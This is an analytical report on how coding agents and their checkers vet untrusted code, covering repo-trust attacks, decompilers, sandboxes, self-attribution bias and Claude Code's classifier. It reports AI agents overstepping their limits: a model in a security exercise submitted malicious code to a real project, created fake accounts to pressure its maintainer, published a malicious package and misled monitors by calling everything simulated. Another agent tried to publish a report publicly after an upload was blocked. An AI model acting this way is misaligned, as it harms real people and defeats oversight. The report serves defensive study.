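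Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, kept the harmful code outside the project. In their demonstration for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, they asked Claude Code to get a freshly downloaded project running. While fixing what looked like a routine error, Claude Code started the project's setup script, which fetched a value from the internet and ran it as a command. This gave an attacker control of the machine, and the attacker could change the command at any time without touching the project.

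Nobody could have found the final command in the project, but the setup script openly ran whatever text came back, and a judge that opened the script could have blocked it for that reason alone. Hall and Engelbrecht's conclusion that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch this is therefore too strong. Real attackers make such code harder to spot. In a campaign against developers that Microsoft described, altered copies of ordinary JavaScript libraries decoded a hidden address and fetched the harmful code when the developer started the application.

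In the third case, no judge saw the code. Codex and Claude Code ask users whether they trust an unfamiliar project. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) shows that once the user said yes, a project's settings could make either agent run the project's code before the user typed anything. In Codex, the settings started a helper program that supplies the agent with tools. In Claude Code, they replaced a program that the agent runs automatically at start-up with one from the project. Neither route required a response from the model or approval of a command.

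Codex makes users review hooks, which are commands that a project attaches to particular moments in a session. But the review doesn't cover the contents of scripts that hooks refer to, and neither of Datadog's routes used a hook. Attackers posing as recruiters have used similar tricks in practice. They persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, and the code editor Visual Studio Code then ran a task from the project. Trusting a project therefore means agreeing to run its code, and most users do this before reading any of it.

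### Reading further before the run

One response is to look at more of the code. Static analysis examines a program without running it. It can cover a single command, or the command plus every script it calls and every package it installs. It shows what the code could do, such as which files it reads and where it sends them. It can include parts of the program that rarely run, so a reader can find an upload scheduled for next March.

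Static analysis can't cover code that hasn't been fetched yet. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will really run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch. For fetched code, this helps only if the machine then runs the copy that the judge inspected, because the server may send something different the next time. An agent could save the download, read it and run the saved copy. This is easy for one script, but it doesn't work for a program that keeps fetching new instructions.

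Compiled programs, which an agent may download as tools or receive inside packages, are also hard to judge. Compiling discards most of a program's names and much of its structure. A decompiler tries to reverse this and produces approximate source code, usually in a form of C with placeholder names.

The quality of decompiled code depends on the tool. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three tools on a 50 MB web server written in Go. Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, took 40 minutes to load the file and returned incorrect data. Radare2, also free, took 6 minutes and produced poor code. IDA Pro, a commercial product, took 5 minutes and produced code good enough for an expert to work with. An agent that has only free tools may therefore be judging a program from incorrect or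 poor decompiled code.

Giving a model the output of two decompilers can help it identify malware. Efe and Raina (2026), in *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, compiled 50 malicious and 50 harmless C programs and gave five inexpensive models the output of Ghidra, RetDec (another free decompiler), or both. Four of the five models had their best F1 with both outputs, mostly because they missed less malware. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite improved from 75% to 89%.

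The gain may depend more on the model being weak than on the decompilers. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% with RetDec alone and 85% with both decompilers. Flash-Lite also reached 89% to 90% with a single decompiler when the prompt listed common signs of malware, and adding the second decompiler then lowered its score. None of the programs were packed or deliberately made hard to decompile, so the test probably overstates how well all the models perform.

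### From decompiler to verdict

The simplest design gives a model the decompiled code and asks whether it is malicious, while newer systems let the model investigate first. In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (2026), the best of four general-purpose models reached 82.5% precision and 74.4% recall with the simplest design.

Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes an early example, a 2025 prototype that receives a file with no information about its origin or purpose. It works as follows:

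1. Automated tools identify the file type, its structure and the areas worth examining.
2. Ghidra and another analysis framework, angr, reconstruct the program's control flow.
3. A language model works through the key functions, calling decompilers and other tools, and summarises each one.
4. Each finding goes into a log of evidence that a person can check later.
5. A validator compares the claims in the draft report with that log and with statements from human experts.
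6. The system writes a final report and classifies the file as malicious or benign.

The validator matters because models misread code even when their verdict is right. In one of Microsoft's examples, Project Ire correctly identified a program that shuts down antivirus software, but mistook another function in the program for a defence against debugging. The validator marked that claim as unsupported.

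On public sets of Windows drivers, Project Ire had 98% precision and 83% recall. Microsoft then tried it on nearly 4,000 files that its other automated tools could not classify and that were waiting for human experts. Precision was still 89%, but recall fell to 26%. The models could not have memorised the files, which were newer than their training data. The test was deliberately hard, since the other tools had already caught the easier malware. It still gives a fair picture of how much a careful second look adds after ordinary scanners, which is about a quarter of the malware they could not classify.

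*TRIAGE-CPG* (Sava, Küchler and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, limits how much code the model reads, because a compiled program can contain thousands of functions, far too many to show a model. Ghidra decompiles the program, and a fixed formula picks about a tenth of the functions (at least 10, if the program has that many, and at most 75), favouring long ones and ones that call the operating system. The model describes what each function does, rates how suspicious it is and gives the strongest innocent explanations. It can then follow calls to up to 30 more functions. Finally, it reviews the collected evidence, without reading any more code, and classifies the program as "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious".

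Eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged 600 Windows programs, half of them malicious. The best model read about 40 functions per program, out of an average of 1,000. It labeled 65% of the malware malicious, 12% suspicious and 23% benign, and it cleared 94% of the harmless programs.

The next table compares these results. Its last column shows what precision would be with 73 harmless files for each malicious one, the ratio that Ryan and colleagues estimated for PyPI. Windows programs will have a different ratio, so this column is only an illustration. The figures in it and the TRIAGE-CPG precision figures are calculated from the reported rates.

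| Test | Malware flagged | Harmless files flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at 73 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Ire, Windows drivers | 83% | 2% | 98% | 36% |
| Project Ire, hard files | 26% | 4% | 89% | 8% |
| TRIAGE-CPG, "malicious" only | 65% | 4% | 94% | 18% |
| TRIAGE-CPG, "malicious" or "suspicious" | 77% | 6% | 93% | 15% |

Sava and colleagues used only programs that were flagged by no antivirus engine or by at least ten. This makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves out the disputed programs, where a checker most needs help. They also found that the balance between errors depended on the model. Some models cleared most harmless programs and issued few warnings, while others caught more malware but sent many more harmless programs for further analysis. A security team has analysts to examine programs marked "suspicious", but a coding agent can only refer them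 to the user.

Reading only a small part of a program can miss the harmful code. When Sava and colleagues' formula missed the relevant functions, the model's later exploration rarely found them. VirusTotal (2025), a service that scans files for malware, instead condenses each program to fit into a single model call. It tried this on all 9,981 new Mac programs it received in one day, so speed is not a major obstacle. But condensing a program may remove the lines that matter.

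Backdoors inside useful software are harder still to find. Grabowski and colleagues added simple ones to open-source servers and gave agents the compiled programs along with Ghidra and Radare2. In most of the tasks, the agent had to find the exact function that contained the backdoor. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 49% of the tasks. On clean programs, the models falsely reported problems 28% of the time. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a later comparison of 26 models on the same benchmark, ranks Claude Opus 4.6 second.

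In one failure, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a system command, but decided that this was probably a normal feature of the server. It never checked where the command came from, which was a message that anyone on the network could send. The decompiler had worked, and the model had read the line correctly. The model's mistake was to assume an innocent purpose, which no misleading comment had suggested.

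Grabowski and colleagues would call such a tool practical only if its false-alarm rate were below 0.001%. That standard is sensible for scanning millions of files, but an agent that downloads one unfamiliar program a day could tolerate a rate of 1%, or about four false alarms a year.

### Running the code in a sandbox first

A judge can use dynamic analysis, which means running the code somewhere harmless and watching what it does rather than predicting it. The sandbox records the program's calls to the operating system, its network traffic and its changes to files and settings. Obfuscation is less effective against this method because the program has to decode its hidden addresses and unpack its hidden parts before it can use them. The sandbox can also capture code that arrives during the run. OpenSSF's Package Analysis project, which examines open-source packages, identified litellm 1.82.8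 as malicious because of the commands it executed, according to OSV's *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026).

Much known malware also acts at once. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Tan, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) examined a collection of malicious packages in which 16,223 had a recorded trigger. About 96% of those acted on installation, so installing them in a sandbox would have set them off. However, the collection records behaviour seen in sandbox runs, and sandboxes are best at finding packages that act on installation, so packages that wait are probably more common than it suggests.

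A run shows what the program did once, on one machine. *Evasive Intelligence* describes malware that exploits this through conditional execution, hiding its harmful part if it finds signs of a test environment. According to *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026), such malware may check the machine's hardware, its timing or whether anyone is moving the mouse. In the same work, a language model helped write sandbox rules that defeat these checks, and the rules exposed behaviour in known malware that an ordinary run had not. But each rule deals with a particular check, so malware writers can respond with new checks.

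Code can also behave differently during a test for reasons unrelated to hiding. The litellm malware tried to spread across a company's servers only if it found credentials for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of machines. An empty sandbox would have revealed the theft but not the attempt to spread, and realistic fake credentials would have revealed more. Even a perfect imitation of the user's machine wouldn't be enough in Hall and Engelbrecht's case, because the attacker could supply a harmless command during the test and a harmful one an hour later.

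The records are incomplete. Tan and colleagues staged seven attacks and compared what different kinds of monitoring captured. The best single source captured fewer than 40% of the expected attack steps, and combining two well-chosen sources captured about 1.6 times as many. The gaps matter less to a checker than to an investigator, since one clearly harmful step is enough to block the code. But attackers often use ordinary system tools, which leave traces that look like routine administration.

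A sandbox run is therefore much better at showing that code is malicious than at showing that it is safe. The judge hardly needs to read the code of a charting package that sends a fake password file to an unknown recipient, but learns little if the package does nothing unusual for five minutes. Running the code also takes more work and time than reading it, because someone has to maintain a secure environment and the agent has to wait for the result.

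### Checking where a package comes from

A judge can also use a package's name, version, publisher and release history to check how it reached the registry, without reading or running it. In the litellm case, this revealed more than the public source code did. FutureSearch found that the malicious version had no matching release on the project's GitHub page, although legitimate versions normally had one. PyPI also supports digital attestations, which let users detect that a release didn't come through the project's usual publishing process.

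Lock files guard against changed dependencies by recording the exact version of each package and a checksum, a short value calculated from the file's contents. The installer rejects a file that no longer matches its checksum. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of litellm installs had no fixed version and fetched the latest one, though this is a rough figure based on comparing downloads during the attack with the usual rate. LiteLLM reports that users of its official Docker image, a ready-made installation with fixed dependencies, were unaffected. A lock file doesn't help if the locked version was already malicious, because the installer will install that same version again.

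Another option is a cooldown, which tells the installer to ignore releases newer than, say, three days. A one-day cooldown would have avoided the malicious versions of litellm and telnyx, another package that attackers compromised around the same time. PyPI quarantined telnyx after 3 hours and 42 minutes. Cooldowns also delay security fixes, so PyPI recommends pairing them with a scanner that lets urgent updates through. They also depend on somebody else finding the problem first. FutureSearch found the litellm malware because it had installed a malicious version. If everyone waited three days, discovery would fall to automated scanners and researchers, and slower attacks would still get through.

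All of these checks take little effort, and an agent could make them before every install. They don't catch malicious code when its history looks normal. An attacker who controls a project's usual publishing process can produce a release with all the right records, and a stranger's new repository has no earlier history to compare with. Provenance establishes who released the code and how, which is useful evidence about intent but doesn't show what the code does.

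### Containing the run instead of judging it

Each of these methods misses some harmful code, which raises the question of whether judging is the right approach. Datadog Security Labs point out that an attacker needs only one hiding place, while a reviewer has to find them all. They advise opening unfamiliar projects in disposable environments that contain no sensitive credentials. Malicious code then has nothing valuable to steal, and the user can throw the environment away.

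The great strength of this approach is that it doesn't require a verdict on the code, so it works equally well on obfuscated code, camouflaged code and code that arrives halfway through the run. A container around the whole agent also covers code that runs before the first prompt, which a checker that only reviews the agent's proposed commands would never receive. It helps with overreach and honest mistakes too. If the agent has no access to the home directory, for example, it can't delete it.

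Setting up a container for an agent takes modest effort. The software developer Adam Warski wanted to run Claude Code without permission prompts but ruled this out on the main machine. Setting up a container took a couple of hours, perhaps half of them wasted on bad suggestions from AI. An organisation could do that work once for everyone.

The more serious objection is that useful work requires what containment takes away. An agent needs access to a registry to install packages, real data to find out why a report shows the wrong totals, and credentials to deploy a fix. Each exception gives malicious code inside the container the same access.

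Narrow exceptions still help a good deal. A list of permitted addresses would have stopped the litellm upload, because the stolen data went to a domain that the project didn't own. Such a list could not distinguish the backup from the theft in the earlier upload example, because both go to the same storage provider.

The results of the work also have to leave the container. Suppose an agent adds a malicious package to a project inside a disposable environment. The package does no harm there because there is nothing to steal. The user then accepts the finished change, and the package runs on the company's servers with real customer data. In that case, containment has delayed the judgement about the package. The delay helps somewhat, because people have had more time to notice the package and the user may have run more tests.

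Containment is the better first defence against code from strangers because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack. But someone still has to decide, based on what the user wants, which data and credentials should go into the container and which changes and messages should come out. If the user puts a production password inside, every program that runs there has access to it.

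## The acting agent as judge of its own code

Someone has to decide what may enter and leave a container, and giving the job to the acting agent takes the least extra work. The agent has already read the code and the user's request, and it can decline to run something. But agents often accept harmful code without objecting, and they tend to judge their own actions too favorably. Some even take actions that they call harmful when asked about them.

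### Harmful code in the user's request

Chengquan Guo, Xun Liu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind PyGuard, built *RedCode* (2024), an early benchmark of what agents do with risky code. They wrote short Python programs for 25 scenarios, such as deleting a sensitive system file, opening a reverse shell or posting private files online. They then used language models to help produce variations, translate them into Bash (a common shell language) and describe them in plain English, which gave 4,050 test cases.

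In each test, the user asked an agent to run the code or carry out the description. The agent worked in a container with suitable files and servers, and a script then checked what had happened, for example whether a file still existed. This is more reliable than having another model read the agent's account of what it did, which may be wrong or incomplete.

The 19 models, tested in three agent frameworks, ran much of the risky code. They refused more often when the code interfered with the operating system or its files than when it contained a dangerous flaw. They also refused Python code more often than Bash, and refused code more often than a plain-English description of the same operation. Stronger models such as GPT-4 refused more often than weaker ones.

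The result for plain-English requests raises a concern about self-checking, because most of the code an agent writes starts as such a request. In those tests, the agent had to write the harmful program before running it, and writing it didn't seem to make the agent more suspicious.

Refusals on RedCode are only a rough measure of an agent's judgement, because the user explicitly asks for the operation every time and some of the operations have innocent uses. In one scenario the agent is asked to print a system file that any program on a Linux machine can normally read, so an agent that obeys has arguably done its job. The benchmark therefore measures willingness to follow risky instructions more than the ability to spot a stranger's malicious code.

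### Harm hidden in a useful project

A later test was closer to ordinary work with strangers' code. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) inserted harmful code from RedCode into eight popular GitHub projects to make 371 samples. They gave each agent the full text of a project and asked it to package the project as a tool for later use. The request itself was harmless, so the agent could detect the danger only from the code.

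The agents rarely refused. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused one sample in 371 (0.27%). Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 2.7%, and Qwen3-235B, the best of the six models, refused 7.3%.

Shao and colleagues then told two of the models to assess each project's safety first and refuse to package it if it was unsafe. Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose from 7.3% to 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 2.7% to 68.5%. The models could evidently find much of the harmful code but mostly didn't look for it while doing another task. This helps explain the contrast with the package detectors, which score above 95% on plain code but whose only task is to look for malware.

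Some of the improvement may come from general suspicion rather than better judgement. All 371 samples contained harmful code, so the test could not measure how often the models blocked harmless code, and a model that became suspicious of everything would also have scored well. Even with the instruction, both models still packaged about 31% of the harmful projects. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones would presumably notice more.

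### Tools the agent made earlier

Agents also save and reuse scripts they have written. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the user first asks the agent to unpack an archive, and the agent may write a tool to do it. The user then asks it to unpack another archive, which an attacker may have built to reach files outside the chosen folder.

Eight models handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In slightly more than half of the unsafe runs, the tool had been vulnerable from the start. In the others, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without the checks the new task required.

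Another case, which the researchers wrote by hand, shows how a tool can become unsafe without changing. An agent made a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records without checking whether removing those details was still enough, and the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

Each model had only 25 cases, so the differences between models mean little. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded all the runs, including its own. The average is still high enough to suggest that agents trust a tool too much when it worked last time.

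### One action, three conversations

None of these tests shows whether an agent judges code differently because it wrote the code. Khullar and colleagues isolated that effect, which they call self-attribution bias. A model with this bias rates an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents the action as the model's own. In their experiments, the action appeared in a user's message in a fresh conversation, in the model's own earlier message, or in the same reply as the rating.

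In one experiment, models wrote patches for real bugs in open-source projects and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers chose bugs that an older model, Llama-70B, had failed to fix, so that many patches would be plausible but wrong. A patch counted as correct if it passed the project's own tests.

The AUROC figures given earlier come from GPT-5's patches. They mean that the judge rated a broken patch above a working one about 1% of the time in a fresh conversation, 8% in a later turn and 11% in the same response, counting ties as half an error. An AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for a judge that can't run the tests, so the size of the drop may be more informative than the exact levels.

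GPT-5's ratings of its own patches rose more for broken patches than for working ones. This brought the two groups' ratings closer together, so no pass mark can fully separate them again. If GPT-5 had added two points to every patch it wrote, the order would have stayed the same, and a developer could have corrected for the bias by raising the pass mark.

In another experiment, Khullar and colleagues planted fake maintainer notes in the comments of project files. The notes requested unsafe code, such as a database query open to injection. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. Because all of these patches were insecure, the experiment measures how often the model approves unsafe code, but not how often it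 blocks safe code.

The largest changes in risk ratings came in a simulated office, where an agent handling company email could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a genuine leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the same leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

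### What the controls rule out

Khullar and colleagues tested whether the models' ratings depended on who was said to have written the patch. They kept the patch in a fresh conversation and changed only the label, telling the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Large changes appeared only when the patch was in the model's own part of the conversation. A developer therefore can't remove the bias by deleting the words "your patch" from the prompt.

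The researchers tried many pairings of writer and judge. The shift toward kinder ratings was strongest when the two were the same model and often vanished when they weren't. The wording of the follow-up question alone doesn't explain this, because it should make a model just as kind to another model's patch in the same position. The models must be responding to something about their own output, though the experiments don't show what.

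Another experiment varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of code. More reasoning weakened the bias in some cases, but not consistently enough for a developer to rely on it.

In a further check using multiple-choice questions, models rated every option, chose one and then rated them all again. This separates a preference for the model's own choice from a general tendency to favour whatever option the prompt puts forward. The models raised their ratings for the option they had chosen, but the effect was weaker and less consistent than with code.

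The results fit the everyday idea of commitment, in which people defend a decision because they made it. Khullar and colleagues make this comparison but do not settle on a cause.

### Why prepared tests flatter self-checking

Tests of a judge normally use prepared examples, which makes it easy to show every model the same ones. But most of the bias comes from a model judging its own output, and these tests leave that out because somebody else produced the examples.

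Khullar and colleagues show how misleading this can be. They put GPT-5's patches into Claude Sonnet 4's side of the conversation, as if Claude had written them, and asked Claude to rate them. Claude's AUROC was 0.99. GPT-5 rated the same kind of patches in the same position, but it had actually written them, and its AUROC was 0.92. A difference in skill is unlikely to explain the gap, because GPT-5 also reached 0.99 in a fresh conversation.

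Suppose a developer tests an agent's self-check on other people's patches, finds that broken ones never score above 5, and lets the agent submit anything it rates 6 or higher. If the agent rates its own broken patches two points higher, those that would have scored 4 or 5 now pass. The developer's test couldn't detect this bias because it included none of the agent's own patches. (These numbers are invented.)

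Prepared examples can also suggest that models are biased against their own work. When the researchers presented ready-made essays on ethical questions as the model's own, seven of ten models became harsher on average, and Gemma 3 27B rated the essays 2.4 points more harmful. But prepared examples of risky computer use, such as responses to scam emails, revealed some leniency. A test on prepared examples therefore can't establish that a self-check is unbiased.

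A better test would have the agent produce its own good and bad actions and then rate them in the format the product uses. This is harder to arrange because a well-behaved agent rarely produces a dangerous action. The planted comments were one way around this problem.

The researchers acknowledge that the study has limits. The tasks and prompts were simple, and no experiment covered a long session with many turns or one in which a summary had replaced the earlier conversation. The researchers had few cases in which a model had done something extremely harmful without prompting. In the prepared computer-use scenarios, models may have realised that the actions weren't theirs, which would make the measured bias too small. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, from August 2025.

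### Recognising harm without refraining

A self-check also fails if the agent reaches the right verdict and then ignores it. The clearest evidence is an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models.

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice network to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model had internet access, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project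 and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted. It discovered the attack after its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system.

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as part of the exercise. An honest mistake of that kind would be a failure to recognise harm. To find out whether it was one, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation in a simulation:

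1. They took the summary of earlier work that the model had in front of it just before it submitted the malicious code.
2. They removed misleading wording and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that an attack would affect real people.
3. In some runs, they let the model carry on with the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its commands.
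4. In others, they gave the model the same summary but asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing for an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

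This failure differs from self-attribution bias. In Khullar and colleagues' experiments, how the question was presented changed the verdict. Here the verdict was often correct, but the model gave it only when asked, and the verdict didn't guide what it did next.

A harness that put the question to the model before each action and enforced the answer would therefore have stopped many of the simulated attacks. It might not have stopped the original one, because with few or no clarifications, Mythos 5 usually did not label the attack harmful and out of scope, even when asked.

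Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent the organisers had set up because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the claim that the maintainer was simulated. If the model were merely bad at weighing evidence, one would expect some of its errors to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training to complete tasks encourages it, but they had no access to the training data and describe their evidence for that cause as indirect.

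Five of the six other models in the main comparison (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear for just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack at all, though it also showed more signs of suspecting it was being tested.

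### Eight current models in a wider test

The institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to see whether the incident was a fluke. Each exercise had a permitted target, and a model could try to reach it by attacking unrelated software that the exercise didn't cover. Järviniemi and colleagues report how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it stopped short:

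| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
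| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column gives reasons to be cautious about some of the low rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because it ran out of context before the end of most of its runs.

Here too, considering the harm didn't reliably prevent it. Depending on the model, from 40% (Mythos 5) to 99% (GPT-6 Astra) of attack runs included explicit reasoning about unwanted real-world consequences.

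GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the output of its commands was fabricated. It may behave differently when it believes the output is real. The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to work that doesn't look like a test.

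All of this concerns security exercises with the safeguards off, in which the model's job was to break into something. A coding agent fixing a web page has much less reason to attack anyone. The weakness in self-checking is most likely to carry over, since an agent can explain away an obstacle in any task it is trying to finish.

### Judgement during a long task

Khullar and colleagues didn't test long sessions, but a separate exercise described in Anthropic's September 2026 assessment offers some evidence about them. In that exercise, a configuration error gave Mythos 5 internet access it wasn't supposed to have. Over nearly 1,900 actions, the model put extensive effort into publishing a malicious package on PyPI. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, all probably security companies' scanners, and PyPI removed it within an hour.

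Anthropic showed the output of each command from that session, on its own, to separate instances of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the session, the model clearly read the output as a sign of the real internet after only 1% of its actions. It treated the output as part of a simulation after 72% of them and didn't address the question after the other 27%.

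The comparison is not quite fair, because Anthropic asked the separate instances a direct question, while the acting model commented only when it chose to. But this difference doesn't easily explain the 72%. The same model, looking at the same evidence, mostly reached the opposite conclusion during the task.

Mythos 5's answers to direct questions also changed during the session. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to about 88% of its answers. The share later fell almost to zero, including when it published the package. It rose to between 30% and 40% after the harness replaced the earlier conversation with a summary for the second time. The first summary hadn't raised the share, so starting from a summary doesn't reliably restore an agent's judgement.

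When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm but continued, Anthropic asked it why. The model stopped or scaled back in only 7% of cases. In 56%, it withdrew the admission and said that everything was certainly simulated.

Reminders of the permitted scope worked better, but not for long. Anthropic replayed the session from points near harmful actions and inserted a message telling the model to deal only with the systems that its task named:

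| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A rule given at the start of a long session may therefore have little effect by the time the agent needs to apply it. A harness could repeat the rule just before each risky action, but it would first have to detect which actions are risky.

Experience from routine work can also weaken an agent's refusals. Shao and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B draw up strategies from three rounds of routine bug-fixing, then asked it to write harmful software. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies, but only 54.4% with them in its prompt. Telling the agent to treat the strategies as reference material and decide for itself raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

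### The case for asking the agent anyway

The acting agent's great advantage as a judge is that it has seen the whole session. In the backup example, the user may have named the storage account forty messages earlier, and the agent can connect that message with the address in the script.

Self-checking also requires little extra computation. It needs no second model, and when the agent is asked a follow-up question in the same conversation, the provider can reuse the computation it has already done on the earlier text. In the packaging test, adding one instruction raised refusals tenfold. If an agent declines to write or run harmful code, it also never proposes that code, so nobody else has to catch it.

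These are good reasons to ask the acting agent, but its approval should not be decisive. In the simulated office, most large errors were on the lenient side, so the agent's warnings about its own actions deserve more weight than its approvals. Mythos 5 was most candid just after choosing its plan, which suggests that a harness should query the agent before the agent has done much work on an approach.

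The argument from context is also weaker than it appears, because a harness can pass the context to a separate judge. Khullar and colleagues point out that the bias they describe is fairly easy to avoid by moving the transcript and the proposed action into a new conversation. The judge has the same information, but the action no longer appears as its own. This costs more because the provider has to process the whole transcript again.

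But a full transcript also contains any text an attacker planted and all the agent's arguments for going ahead. Anthropic ran monitors on its own incidents and let them read the models' reasoning. The monitors missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

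## Separate checkers in coding agents

Claude Code and Codex now both give the decision to a separate model call, which avoids most of the self-attribution bias. But their checkers judge different actions and receive different evidence, and even a very capable model can't account for facts it isn't given.

### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code takes each action the agent proposes through a fixed series of steps, and the first step that applies decides what happens. Anthropic's current documentation gives roughly this order:

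1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow or forbid particular commands, or make Claude Code ask every time.
2. Reading files and editing files inside the project folder need no check, apart from edits to a few protected files.
3. Almost everything else goes to the checker, which Anthropic calls the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

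Auto mode suspends any allow rule that would permit arbitrary code, such as one for every command that starts with `python`. By June 2026, nearly half of active Claude Code terminal users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of those rules covered a whole programming language.

Edits inside the project skip the classifier because checking each one would slow down routine work, and the user can undo them with version control. The classifier can still judge a script the agent wrote when the agent runs it, because the transcript includes the earlier edit. The classifier's instructions are to judge what the script does, not just the short command that starts it.

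As Anthropic described it in March 2026, the classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model answers without reasoning, using a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this stage and run at once. If the first stage flags an action, the same model gets the same text again, but with a final instruction that asks for careful reasoning. Claude Code blocks the action only if the second stage flags it too. The second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.

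When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, which in most sessions is just the name of the rule that applied, and instructs it to find a safer route rather than work around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

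Claude Code also lists blocked actions, and the user can approve one for another try. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to answer, the action stays blocked and the agent continues its other work. The March version ended such runs instead. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

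Claude can also delegate part of a task to another agent. The classifier checks the delegated task before that agent starts, because afterwards the instruction would look as if it came from a user. It then checks each of the agent's actions as usual and reviews the work at the end, when it can only attach a warning to the agent's report.

### What the classifier reads

Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions (a file called CLAUDE.md) and the agent's tool calls, except read-only ones such as searches. Claude Code removes all the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier's input.

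Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user approved something earlier. It removes tool results because planted instructions usually arrive that way. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier can catch this without reading the file, because the agent's action sends passwords to an address the user never mentioned.

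A separate scanner checks tool results before they reach the agent and adds a warning if it finds text that seems intended to take over the agent. An injection therefore succeeds only if it influences the agent despite any warning and then leads to an action that passes a classifier whose input excludes the planted text.

Removing tool results can deprive the classifier of information it needs. In the backup example, the agent might look up which storage address belongs to the user. The classifier would receive the user's request and the upload command, but not the lookup result, so it couldn't determine whether the agent had found the address or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better protection against injection.

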